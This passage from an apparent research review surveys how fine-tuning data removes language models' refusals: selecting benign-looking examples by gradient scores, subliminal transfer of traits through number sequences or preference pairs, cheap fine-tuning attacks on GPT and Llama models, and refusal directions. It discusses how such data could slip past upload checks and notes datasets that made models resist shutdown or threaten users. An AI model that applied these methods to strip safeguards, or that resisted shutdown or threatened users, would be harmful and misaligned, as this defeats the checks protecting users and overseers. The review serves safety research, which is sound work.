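The maths result could be a problem for someone who only wants to make a model better at arithmetic, so He et al. measured accuracy as well as harm after fine-tuning on sets of 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The highest-scoring problems gave an attack success rate of 53.4% and the lowest-scoring 19.4%. Accuracy on new problems rose from 18.4% before training to 21.0% with the highest-scoring set and 19.2% with the lowest-scoring set. Choosing the safer problems therefore lost most of the accuracy gain, but that gain was small, and the 1.8-point difference between the sets is no larger than the typical spread between runs. Representation matching failed on this dataset, with attack success rates of 18.3% for its top 100 problems and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

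*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for format. It scores examples by how far a reply shifts the model's activations along a direction that separates compliant answers from refusals. In all three models tested, the riskiest Dolly examples by this score were brainstorming requests and open-ended questions with long answers. The safest were classification, extracting facts from a passage, and questions about a supplied text. This may not conflict much with the earlier finding about lists, since people often answer brainstorming requests with lists. Dolly has no maths category to compare.

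Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a large public fine-tuning dataset, and marked the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. In the three maths collections they examined most closely, the marked shares were all below 20%, at 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. Within the maths data, marked examples more often had code that crashed or word problems worked through in prose, and less often had explicit algebra. In another part of Tulu 3, simple requests to write a Python function were marked 1.74 times as often as the rest. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that any of them causes harm.

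The risky formats may share a reply that starts answering at once. Zhang and colleagues found that a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in its activations, but had shifted towards compliance. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that direct answers could reinforce a general habit of complying. This would explain why the risky examples are so varied, though neither study tested it by varying how direct the answers were.

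Some of the Dolly examples also aren't very innocuous. One of the high-risk examples Zhang and colleagues print tells a child how to fake a fever to get out of school. They also ranked Dolly's examples, using Llama Guard, a moderation classifier, to estimate how likely each one was to be unsafe. Training Llama-3-8B on the top 1,000 gave an attack success rate of 82.5% on one benchmark, slightly more than the 79.3% from gradient selection. Some of Dolly's effect may therefore come from mildly bad advice that gets past a keyword filter but that a stricter check would catch.

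### Does the result hold on newer models?

He et al. used Llama-2-7B-Chat to select examples from Alpaca, then fine-tuned three other models on them. Gradient-selected examples produced attack success rates of 61.8% for Llama-2-13B, 43.3% for Llama-3-8B and 48.8% for Gemma-7B, compared with 28.8%, 25.9% and 34.2% for random examples. The selected examples were more harmful than random ones in all three models, but the gap shrank from 53.5 points on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 33.0, 17.4 and 14.6. Representation-selected examples transferred somewhat better to Llama-3-8B, at 57.0%.

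Zhang and colleagues repeated the gradient selection from scratch for three models, choosing 1,000 examples instead of 100. The figures below are for DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 9.5% and 12.8% of these requests.

| Attack success rate (%) | Alpaca: top 1,000 | Random | Bottom 1,000 | Dolly: top 1,000 | Random | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
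| Llama-3-8B | 51.3 | 36.8 | 30.0 | 79.3 | 37.0 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 26.3 | 4.0 | 75.8 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 26.3 | 12.3 | 72.5 | 26.8 | 46.5 |

Gradient-based selection still found damaging examples in Dolly, but its advantage on Alpaca was modest, and on Llama-3.1-8B that advantage nearly disappeared. In all three models, the bottom 1,000 Dolly examples were also more damaging than random ones, an oddity He and colleagues had also found with 100. Zhang and colleagues' own score did better, with its top 1,000 Alpaca examples giving 63.8% on Llama-3-8B and 47.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, so gradient-based selection had missed some of the more dangerous examples.

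The least favourable replication is in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which included He and colleagues' 100 Alpaca examples as a comparison. Llama Guard flagged none of them, which is a stronger check than a keyword filter, but they did little damage. On the same benchmark of 520 requests, with answers again rated from 1 to 5, the average harm score was 1.20 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B. Ordinary Alpaca data gave 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00. He and colleagues had reported averages of 3.8 and 4.0 for their two selections on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The studies used different judges and training setups, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the judge alone.

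The figure of 100 examples therefore seems to depend on the model, and perhaps on how it is trained. He et al. found that larger batches weakened the effect. All of these tests used models with at most 13 billion parameters.

### Finding public text to match a known update

He and colleagues searched for examples that resembled harmful ones. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) started from an update instead. They assumed access to a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, but not to the fine-tuning data, and looked for public text that would have had a similar effect.

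SELECT first has the fine-tuned model label every candidate text. It then computes each text's gradient for the last layer only, at several points on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. These points replace the saved checkpoints that trajectory matching uses. Finally, it adds texts one at a time, keeping a running total of their gradients, so that training on the whole selection should move the model from the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones.

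Morris and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. For each of three classification tasks, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, then picked 1,000 substitutes from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The tasks were sorting news stories (AG News), sorting encyclopedia articles (DBPedia) and judging film reviews (IMDB).

| Training set (test accuracy, %) | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
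|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random passages | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| 1,000 with the best individual scores | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| 1,000 chosen by SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| The original 10,000 examples | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

SELECT closed 64% of the gap between training on random passages and training on the original data on AG News, 41% on DBPedia and 33% on IMDB. It used 1,000 passages of at most 64 tokens each, or at most 64,000 tokens in total. The model trained on these passages for up to 100 epochs, compared with three for the original data. With only 100 passages, SELECT did no better than random choice on AG News.

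Scoring each passage separately and taking the top 1,000 worked worse than choosing at random. Morris and colleagues think this is because the highest-scoring passages were too similar to each other. Shared irrelevant directions limit the toy count for ordinary examples in the same way. A method that scores examples one at a time, as He and colleagues' does, may therefore miss a better combination.

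SELECT also worked on two Llama-3.2 models fine-tuned to predict web text. For the three-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 3.31 with random text, 2.30 with SELECT and 2.01 with the original data. The evidence is weaker for the one-billion-parameter model, where SELECT lowered perplexity from 4.15 to 2.61 but simply choosing the most predictable text gave 2.63.

None of these targets was harmful. To apply the method to a harmful update, an attacker would first need the weights of a model that had already undergone it, and so would already have the harmful model. The method would be useful only for attacking a second model whose weights are secret, and Morris and colleagues didn't test whether data selected for one model works on another. They measured accuracy, perplexity and the similarity of the texts, but not how close the retrained weights came to the target.

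The labels are another reason for caution. In the classification tests, the fine-tuned model labeled each passage with a category, so the labels directly showed the task. A model that has lost its refusals would respond to an ordinary Wikipedia passage much as the original model does, because the passage contains nothing to refuse. Only slight differences in the wording of its responses could carry information about refusals.

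### Do influence scores identify causes?

An influence score estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. Unlike a metagradient, which measures the same effect by tracing the whole training run, it uses only the gradients and curvature of the loss at one set of weights. He and colleagues use a simpler version that leaves out the curvature. If such scores identify causes, removing high-scoring examples or counting them twice should change the behaviour as predicted.

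Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, checked this by retraining models with 2.5% of the fine-tuning data altered and everything else the same, including the order of the examples. They mainly studied whether models admit that a question has no known answer, then repeated the experiment for safety refusals with OLMo2-7B. The table gives safety scores on harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on unaltered data scored 0.792.

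| Change to the chosen examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Count them twice | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite the replies to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite the replies to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal had the same small effect as deleting those that supposedly undermined it. Rewriting the replies had large effects. Choosing which examples to rewrite by influence score worked better than choosing at random when the new replies encouraged refusal, but only slightly better on this benchmark when they discouraged it. The advantage was larger on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, where replies discouraging refusal reduced safety from 0.841 to 0.416 with selected examples and to 0.631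 with random ones.

These results don't refute He and colleagues, because training on only 100 selected examples is a far more drastic change than doubling the weight of 2.5% of a large dataset while the other 97.5% still trains the model to refuse. But the results are a reason to doubt that high-scoring examples *cause* weaker refusals in ordinary training. They also suggest that a few selected examples hidden in a large, varied upload may have much less effect than they would alone.

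Reddy and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 ranked highest by He and colleagues' score and trained three small models on the rest. An automated jailbreak succeeded against these models 46.3%, 35.3% and 49.0% of the time, compared with 47.7%, 38.0% and 48.3% after training on the full dataset. Filtering with their own gradient score lowered the rates to 37.0%, 30.3% and 41.3%, so some gradient scores do identify examples that affect jailbreak success. It is unclear why this one does. It uses only unsafe answers as references, the design that failed for He and colleagues, and it removed about 40% of two collections of safety-training data, including some plain refusals. In part, it probably just measures whether an example is about a harmful subject.

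Changing the examples is a better test of cause than ranking them. For harmless data, the clearest case is still the list experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where attack success quadrupled when the answers became lists, while the questions and the number of examples stayed the same. He et al. ran that test on only one model. Their selected examples had weak results on Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, so it is unclear whether lists would have the same effect on those models.

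## How can data unrelated in meaning carry a behaviour?

Like harmful answers, the lists and maths problems that weakened refusals did what the user asked. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the training data have no visible connection with the behaviour they produce. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers acquires the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and many later studies have examined when and why it happens.

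### From a teacher's numbers to a student's preferences

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the original experiment to test how general the effect is. The teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to love a certain animal. It continued 30,000 short sequences of numbers. The researchers removed malformed answers and kept 10,000 of the rest, so the training set contained only numbers. The student was another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, without the system prompt. For most of the animals tested, the trained student named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than did a control student trained on numbers from a copy with no special instruction.

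Preferences for politicians transferred even more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. But students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control student did. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less well than numbers. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B showed almost none.

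Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from the control numbers. It scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing; a perfect score is 1. A provider could still reject an upload of 10,000 rows of meaningless numbers because it has no obvious purpose.

### Why the starting weights matter

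The effect is most reliable when teacher and student begin as copies of the same model. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain this with a small image classifier. The network has one output for each of the ten digits, plus extra "ghost" outputs that play no part in classification. Training the teacher to recognise MNIST digits changes its ghost outputs only because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise. It ends up recognising digits much better than chance, even though it never sees a digit or a label during training.

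For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, that determines both its digit output, 2w, and its ghost output, 3w, and that w starts at 1. Training on digits moves the teacher to w = 1.5, which raises its ghost output from 3 to 4.5. A student that also starts at w = 1 and learns to output 4.5 must move to w = 1.5 too, so its digit output rises from 2 to 3, as the teacher's did. If a student's random starting weights instead make its digit output −2w, copying the ghost output still moves w to 1.5, but its digit output falls from −2 to −3, the opposite direction from the teacher's.

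Li and colleagues prove a general version for one small training step by each model. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the digit outputs, and let the matrix K measure how strongly training on the ghost outputs changes the digit outputs. The student's digit outputs then change by

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, K K^{\top} g$$

where η and η_T are the two learning rates. The resulting change in the loss is approximately g · Δz = −ηη_T‖Kᵀg‖², which can't be positive. Copying the ghost outputs therefore either lowers the loss on the teacher's task or leaves it alone. K appears twice because the teacher's training altered the ghost outputs through the same inner weights that now carry the student's training back to the digit outputs. With different starting weights, the two factors would be different matrices, and their product could push the loss either way.

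The proof is weaker over many steps. Part of the change keeps this helpful form, but the weights drift and training on other images interferes. In the experiments, transfer still required shared starting weights. It improved with more ghost outputs, since each one gives the student more information about what changed inside the teacher. Noise images worked better than real ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise activating all parts of the network. In a language model, the number tokens play only roughly the role of the ghost outputs, because the student is usually trained on one sampled token at a time and not on the teacher's exact outputs.

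### What the student picks up

Part of the signal is how often each number occurs. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced a teacher's sequences with synthetic ones resampled from the teacher's number distribution. The synthetic sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in three versions of Pythia-160M, a very small language model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that limiting the teacher to single digits made the effect stronger, although they had expected a smaller range of numbers to carry less information. They suggest that a smaller set of tokens concentrates the signal.

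The student seems to learn the trait as a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour by shifting its activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers with such a vector added. The students' activations always moved in the direction of the teacher's vector, even when their answers didn't show the trait. A student can therefore pass a behavioural test and still have learned something from the data.

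The student learns the teacher's trait imprecisely. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 colours, cities or animals as a favourite and measured how the student's probability of naming each of the 30 changed. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 of those 678 a closely related answer did. The numbers the student trains on carry only a rough direction, which would be a serious flaw for someone who wanted one exact result but less of one for someone who wanted a broad shift, such as weaker refusals.

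### Weak correlations that add up

Subliminal learning would be a narrower threat if it always needed a teacher to write the data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, argue that ordinary datasets already contain examples with the same kind of hidden pull. They start from a regularity in log-probabilities. For a system prompt s, a user's prompt p and a reply r,

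$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here φ(s) is a list of roughly 10,000 numbers that depends only on the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is an equally long list that depends only on the prompt and reply, and the angle brackets are a dot product. The log-probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible system prompt and a column for every possible pair of prompt and reply. The formula means that each cell can be computed from one list for its row and one for its column, so the table is far simpler than its size suggests. Earlier measurements on a range of language models support this as an approximation.

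A system prompt such as "You really love owls" then corresponds to a direction, v = φ(s) − φ(∅), where ∅ is an empty system prompt. An example's pull in that direction is

$$\log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p] \approx \langle \psi(p, r),\, v \rangle$$

Suppose a reply about household budgets has a log-probability of −40.0 normally and −39.9 with the owl prompt, so its pull is 0.1. Nothing in the text concerns owls, but the prompt makes the model very slightly more likely to produce it.

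Lecture notes with the same title by Shetty, Syla and Li (2026) set out the remaining steps. They assume that fine-tuning leaves ψ nearly unchanged and mostly moves φ(∅), the model's default state, in a direction influenced by the sum of the training examples' ψ vectors. If most examples pull slightly towards v, their sum pulls strongly towards it, and the model starts to behave as if the system prompt were there. This also explains the number sequences, because a teacher's outputs are, on average, at least as probable with its system prompt as without it, so their average pull can't be away from v.

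In the toy calculation for ordinary examples, if each example moves the model 0.02 towards the target, the combined update has a cosine similarity with the target of about 0.2 after 100 examples and 0.89 after 10,000. Effects this weak therefore matter only in large datasets.

### Picking pairs from real data

To test the theory, Aden-Ali and colleagues used preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred reply r⁺ and a rejected reply r⁻. Training on a pair makes r⁺ more probable relative to r⁻. Their method, logit-linear selection, gives each pair the score

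$$\Delta = \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid s, p]\big) - \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p]\big)$$

and keeps the pairs with the highest scores. If the log-probability of r⁺ exceeds that of r⁻ by 2.0 normally and by 2.3 with the system prompt, the score is 0.3.

The same approach works in principle for single replies, but Aden-Ali and colleagues warn that it may be less effective. Replies in an ordinary fine-tuning dataset are less varied, and their vectors all lean towards some other behaviour. Subtracting the vectors of two replies to the same prompt removes much of what they share, much as He and colleagues' safe references did.

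In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the researchers removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour before training. The behaviours ranged from liking an animal to adopting the persona of an evil ruler. Models also began answering in a language absent from their training data, in one case Spanish. The tests used no system prompt and counted, for example, how often a model mentioned the animal while answering general-knowledge questions.

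Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used OLMo-2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to choose 25,000 preference pairs out of 740,000, or about 3.4%. They made one selection to increase sycophancy and another to increase misalignment. Training on each selection raised its target trait compared with both the untrained model and a model trained on random pairs. The five student models included Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are unrelated to OLMo. A customer could present such data as an ordinary preference dataset, which would look less odd than rows of numbers. But 25,000 pairs is a large upload, and the customer would need a service that accepts preference data.

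### Why it takes so many examples

Typical experiments with number sequences use about 10,000 examples to instil one preference, a hundred times as many as He and colleagues needed to weaken refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat. This ratio is only a rough guide because the behaviours and models differ. In one test with a model that handles images and text, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that increasing the number of examples from 512 to 8,000 roughly tripled the gain, from 3.17 to 9.92 points. In some other settings, more data didn't help.

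A small dataset might fail to pass on a trait because it contains too little information about the trait, or because that information is too noisy to learn from. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, separated these possibilities by using a known steering vector as the trait, which let them measure directly how much of it a student recovered. Some students trained on the number tokens that the teacher had sampled, while others trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities for the same sequences. Students trained on full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, which students trained on sampled tokens could not do even with tens of thousands.

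Sampling can hide small changes in a teacher's probabilities. Suppose a preference for cats raises the probability of some number from 10% to 11%. The difference is explicit in the teacher's probabilities, but a student trained only on samples needs about 3,600 of them before the difference is twice the typical sampling error.

Training then makes the noise worse. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, the first gradient doesn't point along the trait vector. It favours directions in which a small change to the model greatly alters the numbers, and underweights those in which the numbers barely change. Further training gradually restores the neglected directions, but it also amplifies the sampling noise in them. If λ measures how sensitive the numbers are to a given direction and N is the number of training tokens, the expected squared error from noise grows towards

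$$\frac{1}{N\lambda}$$

as training continues. A direction with a tenth of the sensitivity therefore needs ten times as many tokens for the same accuracy. In one experiment with 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 steps and then rose. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, and with 8,000 sequences it came after 880 steps.

New samples help because their errors cancel, whereas repeated samples just repeat the same errors. Chen and colleagues found that having the teacher write fresh answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. They studied only students that learn a single vector, so it isn't certain that noise explains how much data LoRA or full fine-tuning needs.

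Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested repetition in a more realistic setting. They trained a student on a biased teacher's answers to everyday requests and maths problems, keeping the total at 16,000 examples, including repeats. When the student saw 16,000 different examples once each, it named the teacher's favourite animal 34% of the time. When it saw 1,000 examples 16 times each, it did so only 2% of the time, although it learned just as much maths. With 8 or 16 repetitions, the preference rose and then fell during training. Chen and colleagues' analysis would predict this pattern, but Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the student memorised particular wordings, and they call the mechanism unclear.

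Examples that openly demonstrate a task can still teach it when they are repeated many times. GRADMM's five film reviews worked with hundreds of repetitions each, and the maths training in this experiment still worked with 16. A faint statistical bias seems to need fresh examples, so anyone trying to hide a trait this way can't easily make up for a small upload by requesting more epochs.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

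Most open-model experiments used LoRA, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on it. The rank of a LoRA update is the number of columns in its thin matrix B, which limits how complex the update can be. With 10,000 examples, transfer was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and strongest in between. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

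Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. One Qwen student, trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% when tested with no system prompt. Most of the effect disappeared when they switched off the LoRA update at the word "Qwen" in the prompt and left it on everywhere else. On this view, the student learns to adjust its numbers whenever a familiar piece of text appears, and it picks up the preference as a side effect.

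The claim about rank has not held up well. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one under the usual LoRA scaling. In later experiments with the rate tuned for each rank, even the lowest ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning failed with that amount but succeeded with more. Every rank tested worked with 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning approached the same strength as the data grew to a million. For preference pairs chosen by logit-linear selection, transfer generally rose with rank. LoRA is therefore not required, but at low rank it can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Tuning the learning rate does not address the separate finding about context.

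Models differ in how strongly they show the effect, but "no effect" in these studies may often mean an effect too weak to change the model's answer. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, and Hu and colleagues saw very little in two Llama-3 models. Yet Hu and colleagues could recover the trait from data written by those same models, so the data contained a signal that the students had failed to learn. The Llama students did acquire the trait when the researchers trained only their token embeddings or added extra tokens to the system prompt. Zhao and Zhong, who measured small changes in probability instead of counting answers, also found structured shifts in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Nobody has explained why Ministral resists the effect, and van der Weijden and colleagues point out that an explanation could be useful for defence.

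### Transfer between model families

The teacher and student need the same starting weights, but a customer of a closed service can meet this requirement without possessing them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with no access to the weights. A service that sells both a model's answers and the right to fine-tune that model gives customers a matching teacher and student.

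Some data can also carry a behaviour between model families. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiment, the 34% preference transferred from a Qwen teacher to a Llama-3.3-70B student, even though the researchers had removed every answer that contained the animal's name or one of 20 related keywords, or that an AI judge had flagged. Maths answers alone weren't enough, and most of the effect came from the everyday requests. In the same study, more complicated hidden habits transferred much less well from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, which belongs to the same family but has different starting weights. Prasanna and colleagues think an animal preference may transfer more easily because it is so simple, and that part of it may just be a word becoming more prominent.

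Data probably carries a trait between different models when it relies on associations that most models share. A link between cats and the number 417 would be an accident of one model's weights, so another model would be unlikely to have it. Open-ended prose can reflect a preference through word choice and emphasis, and models trained on similar text would make similar connections. The log-linear account assumes that different models have roughly the same ψ, which fits transfer through ordinary prose much better than the usual failure of number sequences to transfer between model families. The data most likely to work on an unfamiliar model may also be less well hidden, because its links with the trait exist outside any one model.

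### Compact or only inconspicuous?

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this trade-off and the main evidence that small datasets can have hidden effects. They searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets of about 150 prompts and replies that would make a small Qwen model show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user, and found 6,575. When they trained five other Qwen and Llama models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. This figure was 84% for datasets whose effect AI auditors had predicted correctly and 53% for those that none of the auditors got right. People also found the effects hard to predict. In 63% of trials, machine learning researchers named a behaviour that the dataset caused, when guessing would have given 50%.

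A dataset of 150 examples is small for this field, but the effects were often modest. A dataset counted as successful if it reliably raised a behaviour above its normal rate, and some failed to do so again when the researchers retrained on them. Most datasets also caused more than one behaviour. Of the 64 used in the human study, 67% increased resistance to shutdown, whatever behaviour they were meant to cause. Ye and colleagues believe this is because fine-tuning made the model more likely to engage with such questions instead of giving a disclaimer or a stock refusal. Some of these side effects may therefore reflect the same general weakening of refusals that He and colleagues produced with lists. Logit-linear selection did poorly at this size. A version for single replies produced one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and only four had a measurable effect.

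Number sequences seem better suited to keeping a dataset inconspicuous than to keeping it small. The trait takes little information to describe, since a few hundred sequences are enough when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities. But fine-tuning services that accept only text limit the student to sampled tokens, which are noisier, so thousands of distinct examples are needed. A check that rules out any connection in meaning appears to make N(C, τ) much larger without making the target unreachable. Datasets of ordinary prose can be smaller because they are allowed some connection with the behaviour, however faint. None of these experiments tried to remove a model's refusals, so N is still unknown for a harmful update carried entirely by unrelated data.

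## Why does weakening refusals take so few examples?

Ten openly harmful examples can be enough to remove most of a model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. GPT-4 rated each model's answers to 330 new harmful requests from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Fine-tuning on ten examples cost under $0.20 and raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%. A hundred examples raised it only to 91.8%, so fewer than ten may be enough.

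*Shadow Alignment* (2023) reports similar results for eight open models. After training on 100 examples, they answered between 98% and 99.5% of 200 harmful questions, all from categories absent from the training data. One of the models, Llama-2-13B-Chat, had received about 100,000 examples of safety training. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 340 examples, or 87,743 tokens. It then complied with 94.9% of 59 test requests, but still refused 6 of 16 more complex ones when asked directly. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was no harder to change. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues used 100 harmful examples to raise its attack success rate from 0% to 96.4%.

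| Model | Harmful examples | Harmful answers before (%) | After (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8 | 88.8 | *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10 | 0.3 | 50.0 | *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 0.3 | 80.0 | *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 50 | 0.0 | 93.0 | *Shadow Alignment* |
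| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | 0.0 | 99.5 | *Shadow Alignment* |
| GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8 | 94.9 | Zhan and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 1.5 | 95.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 0.0 | 96.4 | Zhang and colleagues |

The studies used different requests and judges, so small differences between rows mean little. Ordinary data had a smaller effect in the 2023 tests, where one pass through the whole Alpaca dataset raised the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. Xie, Song and Luo (2025) report in *Attack via Overfitting* that ten benign question-answer pairs can weaken refusals about as much as ten harmful ones.

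### The first few tokens of a reply

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each reply start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve much of its effect just by making the model start one.

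The probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, unchanged. The whole reply becomes 500 times less likely, but fine-tuning only has to raise the first token's probability to restore it. This can happen quickly because a token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about ten bits and produces a large gradient.

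Qi and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of harmful answers. The differences were large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and the gradient were also largest at the start of the reply. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Harmful examples on very different subjects probably reinforce each other so strongly because they all push the model away from the same few opening words.

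Researchers tested this explanation by changing the training loss to penalise changes to the model's predictions strongly for the first five tokens and only weakly for later ones. After training on the same kind of harmful data, Llama's attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. For Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models could still learn other tasks. Llama scored 50.1 on summarising conversations with the penalty and 51.7 without it, although the penalty lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by about four percentage points.

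But shallowness can be only part of the explanation. Qi and colleagues also deepened Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by teaching it to return to a refusal after a harmful answer had begun. The model then lost less of that training when fine-tuned on ordinary data. Harmful data still broke it, though in several cases less completely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes another way to deepen safety training, which nearly tripled the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Deeper training gives fine-tuning more to undo, but a customer who supplies full harmful answers is training the model at all of those positions too.

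### A few directions inside the model

Refusal may depend on only a small part of a model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the average activations for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

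If refusal depends on one direction, an update doesn't have to specify much to disable it. But one direction doesn't fully explain refusal. With that direction removed, Llama-2-7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests when given its standard system prompt and 79.9% without the prompt. Something in the prompt can apparently support refusal through another mechanism.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, including refusals of dangerous requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks the model can't perform. The cosine similarities between the directions were mostly 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the direction for dangerous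 requests nearly eliminated refusals of that kind, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. *Minionese* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which one group found whole families of directions that can control refusal and another found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. Refusal therefore seems to involve several directions, though few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations.

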